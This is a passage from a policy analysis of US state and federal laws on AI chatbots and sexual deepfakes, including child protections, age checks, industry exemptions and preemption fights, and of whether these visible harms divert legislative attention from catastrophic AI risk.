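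Adam's Law covers more of what the Raines allege. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output. These include output that discourages a child from telling an adult about a health or safety worry, encourages the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claims a special understanding of the child, or helps the child hide their chatbot use from a parent. The parent-controlled default settings turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and limit a child to an hour at a time and two hours a day.

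Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue if the child suffers actual harm, which for emotional harm means serious distress. The July version of the bill also allowed punitive damages, but legislators later removed them.

Adam's Law seems to contain a timing mistake. It deletes SB 243's three protections for known minors without giving a date. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so the deletion would apply from 1 January 2027, but most of the new protections do not start until 1 July 2027. Unless the legislature corrects this or companies keep the old protections voluntarily, children in California could have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

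### New York's list of unsafe features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) defines a chatbot much more broadly than California does. Its definition includes any generative AI system that people talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The bill exempts a chatbot for customer service, research or technical help only if it cannot discuss anything else. ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, so it isn't exempt.

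New York's law treats 12 chatbot features as unsafe for minors. Some resemble those on California's list, but others go further. California targets praise that is "disproportionate to the context", while New York bans all flattery. New York also bans anything framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law gives families no right to sue.

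Two of the bans could work against the law's purpose. A chatbot may not ask a minor unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response, and it may not use anything personal or health-related that the minor revealed more than 12 hours earlier. Read literally, these rules could stop a chatbot from asking a withdrawn child whether something is wrong, or from connecting tonight's message with a suicidal remark made yesterday. California's legislature avoided the second problem by letting chatbots remember what they need to keep a child safe. New York's law has no such exception, though the attorney general can write regulations that might clarify the point.

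### An adult and a 15-year-old with the same assistant

Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old both tell a general-purpose assistant in August 2027 that they are thinking of suicide. The company allows teenagers to use the assistant and has correctly identified both users' ages. The table shows what each user would receive in each state.

| Law | Adult | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 as amended | Referral to a crisis service; a right to sue if injured by a violation | The same |
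| California, Adam's Law | Normally nothing | Time limits, no memory by default, measures against 14 outputs; parental notice or a direct crisis link if the threat is imminent |
| New York, 2025 law | Referral and a reminder every three hours, if the assistant counts as an AI companion | The same |
| New York, 2026 law | Nothing after passing an age check | A ban on all 12 unsafe features |

The third row includes an "if" because New York's definition of a companion refers to memory and unprompted conversation. A company could argue that its homework assistant falls outside that definition and is exempt from the duties that WSHU (2025) described. The second law closes this gap with a broader definition of chatbots, but only for minors.

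New York's 2026 law prohibits companies from offering only one group of users the features it defines as unsafe. Companies can still provide all of these features, including output that facilitates suicide, to adults who pass the age check. Other laws may apply, and a company could face a wrongful-death suit like those against OpenAI.

The result also changes if the company gets the 15-year-old's age wrong. New York's bans depend on whether the operator knows that the user is a minor. If a teenager fools an age check that meets the state's requirements, the company does not break the law by treating that teenager as an adult. In California, the teenager would still get SB 243's crisis referral but would probably lose the law's other protections.

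Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that companies should be held responsible for harm to any user, and that a ban limited to children lets them avoid making the product safer for everyone. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from a privacy group, would protect users of all ages and treat chatbots like any other product that can injure people. That approach fits OpenAI's figures better, but legislators would need to decide how far to restrict what adults can choose to hear.

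### What the Take It Down Act reaches

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent if the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the deepfake shows a minor. Threatening to publish either kind is also a crime.

The image must look authentic to a reasonable person, so a crude fake, or perhaps one with an obvious AI label, may not count. It must also be "intimate", which federal law defines by nudity, sexual fluids or explicit sexual conduct. Most pictures of a person in a bikini don't meet that definition. Many of the Grok images that caused the scandal were probably legal under Senator Ted Cruz's law. Cruz's view is that many clearly violated it, and he may be right about the most explicit ones.

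The platform rules cover websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' own content, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025). A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Victims still have to find each image themselves, and they may have to send a new request if someone crops or edits a copy.

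The act does not criminalize making a deepfake without publishing it, and it does not ban nudification tools. It fits the school cases of 2023 reasonably well but fits Grok badly, because a platform can comply by deleting an image within two days while its own chatbot makes thousands more.

### How companies win exemptions

Companies that can change whom a chatbot bill covers rarely need to defeat it. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills introduced in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in early 2026 with a law that Oregon had just passed. All six closely resembled the Oregon law but were easier on companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could free Google and Meta from many of the duties. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, in some cases leaving all enforcement to the attorney general.

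The third change concerned when a company must treat a user as a child. Arizona's bill protected only "an account holder who is a minor", so a child using a chatbot without an account might not be protected. Hawaii's protections for minors depended on the company having "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" about a user's age. Advocates called such wording a loophole, but the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, thought Hawaii's version could still push companies into collecting too much data.

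Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Similar wording in six states suggests coordination but does not prove who wrote it. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress had seen no model bill and attributed the similarity to Google asking for the same things everywhere. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for federal rules for minors that include crisis protocols, disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a ban on gamified rewards. These rules overlap with several duties in the state laws.

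Colorado's bill had the most momentum in March, and one person familiar with the talks thought legislators might remove its exemptions. The legislature had passed the bill by May. The campaign group Tech Oversight, which published *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, evidently thought the industry had still got what it wanted.

Anthropic is exempt from most of Adam's Law because it bars minors, but this exemption came late. On 1 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed only two exclusions from the definition of an operator, for universities and employers. Over the next two months, legislators added the exemption for companies that bar minors.

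The exemption is defensible, since a company with no child users has no need for parental controls. But it also lets other companies comply simply by excluding teenagers. If enough do so, Adam's Law could have a milder version of the effect that Newsom feared from AB 1064. OpenAI is unlikely to exclude teenagers, because it has a new version of ChatGPT for them.

### Privacy, speech and the loss of useful help

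Protecting children online usually means checking adults' ages too. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) warns that identity checks expose personal data and exclude adults without government documents. Estimating age from behaviour is less intrusive but sometimes wrong, and an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a child has to send a selfie to prove their age. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, would prefer a device setting that parents switch on once and apps must follow.

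California has adopted something close to this. Adam's Law relies first on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. A company can also avoid determining ages by giving all its users the protections for children, but these include a two-hour daily limit that few adults would accept. New York is stricter and requires companies to check any user who claims to be an adult, though they may accept a user's claim to be a child. At least one method of checking must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must also delete the age data once they have used it. These rules reduce the loss of privacy, but a New Yorker who wants the unrestricted version will still have to go through an age check.

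Age checks can also push children toward less safe services. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) cites research finding that after states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the rules. A determined teenager could switch to a foreign chatbot or run an open model at home. This seriously limits what the laws can achieve, but it is a weaker argument against changing a popular product's default settings, because safer defaults still protect the many teenagers who won't go to that trouble.

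The courts have only partly settled how far free speech protections limit these laws. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. Public Knowledge accepts similar limits on erotic chatbots but opposes broad age limits on ordinary conversation, which could restrict what both children and adults can explore. New York's ban on chatbots expressing personal opinions to minors looks especially vulnerable to this argument. A state would reply that it is regulating a product's design, which is also what the Raines and Garcia challenge in their lawsuits. Judge Anne Conway's early ruling in Garcia's case gave that reply some support, but the case settled before a higher court could decide the question.

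Laws against nudification tools raise the same problem. Minnesota banned the tools in 2026, going further than Congress had, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns Grok's conduct and the tools but considers the ban far too broad. To stop the images before anyone publishes them, a state has to regulate software that also makes lawful pictures. If xAI wins, legislators may have to draft a narrower ban or go back to punishing publication.

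ITIF also fears that cautious companies will stop chatbots from discussing suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. It says shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and some teenagers have nobody else to talk to late at night. Adam's Law takes this into account by protecting age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But it also tells companies to keep chatbots from encouraging reliance "for emotional support", and a cautious company might treat any sympathetic conversation as a legal risk. The duty to provide crisis referrals covers the most people and has the fewest opponents. ITIF itself praises the version in SB 243.

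Some of the other provisions, including the time limits and the ban on push notifications, come from social-media law. According to Forlini, OpenAI told California's legislators that ChatGPT has no endless scroll and that most teenagers use it for particular projects. That is a fair objection to a two-hour limit, which would interrupt a student writing a long history essay but would not prevent a dangerous ten-minute exchange. It is a less convincing objection to the lists of outputs, which legislators wrote for chatbots. ITIF also wants companion chatbots and general assistants regulated separately, but Raine used a general assistant, as most teenagers do.

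The worry with deepfakes is that people will demand the removal of legal images. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) accepts that sexual deepfakes do serious harm but still calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The act does give platforms more reason to delete than to keep, since they are immune from lawsuits if they wrongly delete a picture in good faith but risk a federal penalty if they wrongly keep it. Unlike copyright law, it gives people no procedure for contesting a removal. In the act's defence, requests must be signed and specific, platforms violate it only if they fail to "reasonably comply", and each extra day an image stays up gives people time to copy it. A public count of false requests would help show whether this worry is justified, but Congress did not require platforms to keep one.

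### Enforcement so far

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal systems, and the FTC opened a complaints website the day it began enforcing the rules. It also wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties.

The FTC then warned a dozen nudification sites that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removals. Offering the tool itself was not the apparent offence. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. The accusation might fail in court if a site only makes images for its customers and is not mainly a forum. In September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the removal deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The number of complaints would not show how many victims got their images removed.

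The main chatbot laws are too new to judge. New York's second law and most of Adam's Law have not taken effect. SB 243 has applied since January 2026, but companies do not have to report their crisis referrals to the state until July 2027. Those reports will show how often a chatbot displayed a hotline number, but researchers will need other data to learn whether anyone called it.

In the meantime, states have relied on older laws. Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state suit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, and the eight-state suit against OpenAI followed in October. Police have also arrested people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. Prosecutors didn't need a new deepfake law for those arrests because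 such images were already illegal. xAI is a defendant in several lawsuits over such images and is also suing one of its own users, according to Masnick (2026) in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

### Lessons from crime laws named after victims

American legislators have named laws after victims for decades, long enough for researchers to measure the results. The best-known is Megan's Law, under which authorities tell residents when a convicted sex offender lives nearby. New Jersey passed the first version in 1994 after a neighbour with earlier convictions murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka. Kristen Zgoba and colleagues (2008), in *Megan's Law*, compared offenders released before and after the law took effect and found no reduction in repeat sexual offences or in the number of victims.

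*Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (J.J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff, 2011) examined the effects of police registers and public notification separately. Giving the police a register of offenders seemed to reduce crimes against people the offenders knew. Publishing the register may have deterred some first offences, but it appeared to make registered offenders more likely to reoffend, perhaps because they had less to lose.

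AMBER Alerts have a similar record. These public appeals are named after Amber Hagerman, a nine-year-old murdered in Texas in 1996. *A Preliminary Examination of AMBER Alert's Effects* (Timothy Griffin and colleagues, 2007) studied 275 alerts and found that most of the successful ones involved a parent or someone else who probably did not intend serious harm. The alerts rarely seemed to rescue children from the kind of stranger who killed Hagerman.

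These results don't mean that Adam's Law will fail, because a chatbot company has an address, engineers and money to lose, which makes it easier to regulate than a kidnapper. But they do suggest testing the law's parts separately. If California's crisis referrals save lives and its time limits do not, the legislature could drop the limits and offer adults more than a hotline number.

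## Whether visible harms take attention from catastrophic risks

Even a well-drafted chatbot law could have a hidden downside if legislators spent time on it that they would otherwise have spent on catastrophic risk. This crowding-out argument depends on three premises: people and governments can attend to only a few problems at once; harms with victims and headlines get more of that attention than forecasts do; and the attention is diverted from catastrophic AI risks rather than from unrelated business such as road building or tax. There is good evidence that attention is limited, but much less that chatbots and deepfakes take it from catastrophic risk in particular.

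### How limited attention is

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Zhu (1992) described the public agenda as a zero-sum game in which one issue can rise only if another falls. An American network newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. Even when pollsters let people list as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

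Zhu turned this idea into a model. For two competing issues, it can be written as:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of the public most concerned about one issue, such as the federal deficit, and Q is the share most concerned about its rival, such as a war. M is the previous week's news coverage of the deficit, and N is the coverage of the war. The first term represents people whose main concern shifts from the war to the deficit because of deficit coverage, and the second represents people who shift the other way because of war coverage. The constants b and c measure the strength of each effect.

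Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American news and polls from June 1990 to April 1991, when the public's three main concerns were the deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. Deficit news shifted concern from the war to the deficit around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news shifted it back as allied forces built up in the Gulf. But coverage of either issue made people more worried about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the effect on the economy.

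Zhu considered four of the six effects consistent with a zero-sum game, although two of the four were not statistically significant. Zhu also had only 16 polls, and estimated opinion in the weeks between them by assuming it changed at a constant rate from one poll to the next. According to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a later study by Winson Peng and Zhu covered about 60 years of American public opinion and found that competition between issues was more common than cooperation or coexistence.

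Legislatures can handle more issues than a voter can because they divide the work among committees. They have trouble when an issue needs the time of the few people who run the chamber. *Bounded rationality and policy agendas* (2014) traces the idea that every policymaking body has a "bottleneck" in its agenda to Cobb and Elder (1972). According to Jones and Baumgartner's *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), political leaders have to deal with topics one at a time and give too much attention to one while all the others are changing.

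Their evidence comes from budgets. If officials weighed many signals about the world and adjusted spending in proportion, the yearly changes would form a bell curve. American budget data from 1947 to 2003 instead show many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and few in between. Jones and Baumgartner reproduced this pattern by combining five randomly varying signals 10,000 times. When all five counted equally, the results were close to a bell curve, with a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme results are) of 2.94, compared with 3 for a true bell curve. When one signal counted for 80% and the others for 5% each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

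When officials focus on one signal, they make errors about everything else, and the errors build up until they force a sudden correction. "Generals are always fighting the last war," Jones and Baumgartner write. This pattern is worrying for catastrophic risks because a correction after a catastrophe would come too late. But the budget data cover the whole of government, so they are evidence that officials neglect some problems, but not that they neglected any particular problem because of another.

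### Visible harms usually win, but not always

Jones and Baumgartner point out that policymakers had plenty of information before 2004 about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs were published. One reason evidence like photographs matters, according to the psychologist Weber (2006), is that people imagine events in the near future in concrete terms, which stir their emotions, and distant events in abstract terms, which do not. Catastrophic AI risk is similarly abstract and has no identifiable victim.

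*From catastrophic to concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparable, came last in every demographic group.

AI experts have different priorities, so a legislator who puts catastrophic risk second is not simply ignoring expert opinion. In the survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power.

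Catastrophic risk can still win attention without a victim. In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn of the dangers, and leading scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. The British government held an international summit on AI safety that November. No disaster had occurred, but the release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had let people see how fast the technology was improving. Similarly, when Deeptrace published its count of sexual deepfakes in 2019, the predicted danger to elections received more attention than the women in the videos.

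Warnings can also persuade people directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. But these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and few legislators start with an estimate as high as 50%.

### What happened to climate concern during the pandemic

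Psychologists have a version of the zero-sum idea called the finite pool of worry, in which people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Weber describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers made planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

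Some evidence of this comes from outside experiments. *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (Climate Policy, 2020) describes an analysis of surveys of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern about climate change tended to fall when the economy was in trouble, and rises in unemployment could cause strong short-term declines.

COVID-19 was a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone a new worry within a few weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate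 change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

Public discussion changed much more. Evensen and colleagues found that among British tweets with a location, the share mentioning the climate fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that people in the United States shared 80% less material about climate change on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing briefly recovered during that autumn's record wildfires and droughts.

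*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers, including Weber, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence on worry mixed.

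The distinction between worry and attention matters for AI law because lawmaking depends more on legislators' attention. A senator may be as worried about engineered pandemics as ever and still spend the week on chatbots. Polls that find steady concern about catastrophic risk are therefore weak evidence that visible harms haven't taken attention from it.

Catastrophic AI risk may also be more vulnerable to losing attention than climate change was. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of more people's pool of worry over the previous decade, whereas AI risk is a newer worry and opinions about it are probably less settled. On the other hand, chatbots and frontier models often come from the same companies, while a virus and a warming planet have little in common. Worry about chatbots may therefore be less likely to displace worry about catastrophic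 AI risk.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists tested a complaint common among researchers who study bias and discrimination, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. This is the reverse of the crowding-out argument about chatbot laws.

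Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

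In the first experiment, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the last experiment, they asked all three questions.

The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

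| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
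| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate risks was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of those risks. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. People in that experiment rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and as more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read. They expected the two kinds of risk to have roughly equal impact.

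Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That fairly summarizes the results, but rating scales can hide competition between risks. A participant can give every risk a high score, while a committee chair with one free hearing date has to choose. The experiments also measured what people believed just after reading a few headlines, not what they paid attention to in the following weeks, and the pandemic research suggests that the two can differ. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not establish what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

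No published study seems to have directly tested whether stories about chatbot deaths or deepfakes make people less concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The finding on how catastrophic forecasts affect concern about present harms can't be assumed to hold in reverse. A frightening forecast might make present harms seem like early signs of something worse, while a story about one badly designed chatbot might make AI seem like an ordinary consumer problem that a better product would solve.

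Hoes and Gilardi's public data could provide a first test of whether reading about immediate risks makes people less worried about existential ones. One of their groups read only about immediate risks, and everyone in the June experiment also rated existential risks. They plot those ratings but report statistical tests only for the existential-risk headlines.

### The reverse complaint in 2023

Events in 2023 also allow a rough test of the complaint that Hoes and Gilardi studied. After the warnings that spring, critics such as Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that playing up hypothetical harms would divert money and legislative attention from real ones.

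Little that happened in the following months supported the critics. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The best evidence for the critics was the British summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. But its organisers argued that governments could handle matters such as bias through their own laws and existing international talks.

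This evidence is weak and now three years old. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so a change in their priorities might not have been visible by the end of the year. Public interest in AI of every kind was also growing quickly, which could have hidden a decline in catastrophic risks' share of attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar weakness in one form of the complaint, that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment and so draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. A possible shared cause also complicates the argument about chatbot laws, since the spread of ChatGPT and its rivals put more teenagers in contact with chatbots and made frontier models a political issue.

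### Why counting chatbot laws is not enough

Chatbot laws outnumber laws on frontier models. At least four states together enacted six or more chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026. Congress has passed one law on sexual deepfakes and none on chatbots or frontier models. The 464 state bills mentioned earlier are too varied to add much to this comparison.

There would probably be more chatbot laws than frontier laws even if attention were unlimited, so these numbers are not proof of crowding out. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and when one of them publishes a safety plan to satisfy California, people in other states can read it too, so a second state gains less by requiring another. Chatbot bills are also easier to copy, and hardly any legislators vote against protecting children. Frontier bills face determined opposition from industry and sometimes from the White House, and that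 opposition can get provisions removed however much time legislators have to discuss a bill.

A legislature can pass a bill without spending much time on it. The Senate, for example, passed the DEFIANCE Act twice by unanimous consent. A bill that fails after several hearings and months of negotiation can take more time. A fair comparison of the attention given to visible harms and catastrophic risks would therefore count hearings, staff hours and days of debate as well as laws. It would also have to establish what legislators would have done instead. If a committee drops a bill on social media to make room for one on chatbots, the chatbot bill hasn't taken attention from frontier AI.

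California and New York, the states with the most chatbot laws, have also passed frontier AI laws, which is some evidence against the crowding-out argument. In California, Senator Scott Wiener wrote the frontier law, SB 53, and Senator Steve Padilla wrote a chatbot law, SB 243, enacted in the same session. New York has two chatbot laws, and Governor Hochul signed the state's frontier law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after the first and before the second. Both states might still have passed stronger frontier laws with fewer distractions.

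The record in Congress doesn't support the argument either. Congress has not passed a frontier law, but it has not passed the GUARD Act or the DEFIANCE Act either, so chatbots and deepfakes are unlikely to have used up its capacity to legislate. They may, however, have taken up hearings and the time of the few members who specialise in AI. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024) raises the possibility that other issues gain attention when Congress narrows its agenda to one set of conflicts.

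The best test would compare similar states with and without a widely reported chatbot death. If legislators in the states with a death became less likely to hold hearings on frontier models than legislators in the others, that would support the view that visible harms take attention from catastrophic risks, especially if the change began soon after the death became news.

### Whether AI worries rise together

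Many people who work on catastrophic risk reject the idea that visible harms compete with it for attention. They argue that learning about one AI harm usually doesn't make others seem less frightening, and often makes them seem more so. The increase in concern about immediate risks in Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment fits this view, although the June result was smaller and not significant. So does Zhu's finding that news about the war and the deficit made people worry about the recession. Zhu also cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of each either reinforced coverage of the others or was unrelated to it. Chatbot deaths and catastrophic AI risk are arguably related in a similar way.

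Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, once made the distraction argument but said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong. He no longer thought it was true of individuals' opinions or of the coalitions that influence policy. He noted that the AI ethics and AI safety camps had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

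Work on catastrophic risks may do more to reduce everyday harms than the reverse. A pause in developing more powerful models would also delay some of the everyday harms those models might cause, but a crisis line in a companion app does nothing to stop a more capable model from helping someone make a weapon. The two kinds of work can also compete for the same funders and specialists, even if the public worries about both. In 2025, some advocates of catastrophic-risk policy complained that disputes over AI ethics had made the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration and to many in Congress. If they were right, the visible harms damaged their cause through political association rather than by taking attention from it.

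The Centre for Future Generations recommends campaigning on the visible harms. Its paper argues that campaigns about jobs and children can make AI a more important political issue and create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks in general. The message test supports the first claim, since jobs and children were the subjects most likely to mobilise people, but it did not measure whether those people later supported a law on frontier models.

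Weber's research suggests why parents who campaign for chatbot laws might not go on to campaign against catastrophic risks. She describes a "single action bias", in which people worried about a risk take one step to reduce it and then stop, apparently because the step relieves the worry. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming changed how they farmed or sold their crops, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. A parent who campaigned for a chatbot law might likewise feel that the AI problem had been dealt with once the governor signed it. Megan Garcia did not stop at one step on her own issue, and testified in Washington within a week of the California legislature's final vote on SB 243. But she was still asking for protections against chatbots, and a campaign against catastrophic risk would need parents like her to take up a different cause.

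## Child safety as an exemption and a bargaining chip

Chatbot laws can make frontier laws less likely to pass even if nobody's attention shifts. Few legislators will vote against protecting children, so an opponent of state AI regulation may do best to let those bills through and concentrate on stopping the others. A legislator who wanted both kinds of law would then get only one. Surveys about worry could not detect this, because it happens in private calls, committee amendments and the wording of exemptions. In 2025, though, concern for children helped keep frontier laws possible.

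### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz. It exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

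Blackburn thought the exemption was too weak. She said the text could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and Congress should pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) before it blocked state AI laws. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

Democrats and their allies held 47 of the 100 seats, so they needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium. Blackburn's change of mind mattered a great deal, and her reasons were largely concerns about children and the use of people's likenesses. The other 98 votes for removal are not good evidence of the same concerns, because Democrats had opposed the moratorium from the start and some Republicans disliked Washington overriding the states. Cruz, who had introduced the moratorium, voted to remove it once defeat was certain.

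Governor Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. Under Blackburn's compromise, California could probably have kept its chatbot protections for children, but SB 53 would have been at risk. She rejected an exemption for the laws she cared about most, and as a result states kept their power to pass other AI laws too.

In November, President Trump urged Congress to revive preemption. Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, circulated language for the annual defence bill that might have voided many state laws protecting children, Adams (2025) reported for a conservative readership. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing with the bereaved parents, told The Washington Stand's readers that the proposal would leave states unable to stop "deepfake porn" or protect children online. In December, MeriTalk reported that congressional negotiators had left preemption out of the bill. In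 *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, ARI, an advocacy group that had fought the proposal, credited its defeat to a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers. The group had an interest in making the coalition look powerful, but Congress had now rejected preemption twice in six months.

### The executive order and its exemption

Trump then acted without Congress. In a post quoted by StateScoop, he argued that a company could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme.

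An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order therefore also told officials to draft a federal law that could, with a child-safety exemption that barred them from proposing to override lawful state protections for children. The exemption answered the objection that had badly damaged preemption in Congress, but it covers only the draft law and does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

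The exemption also has no provision for adults, whom SB 243's crisis referrals protect too. A legislator who wants to stay safely within the exemption has a reason to write a chatbot law only for minors, so the exemption could lead to narrower chatbot laws as well as fewer frontier laws.

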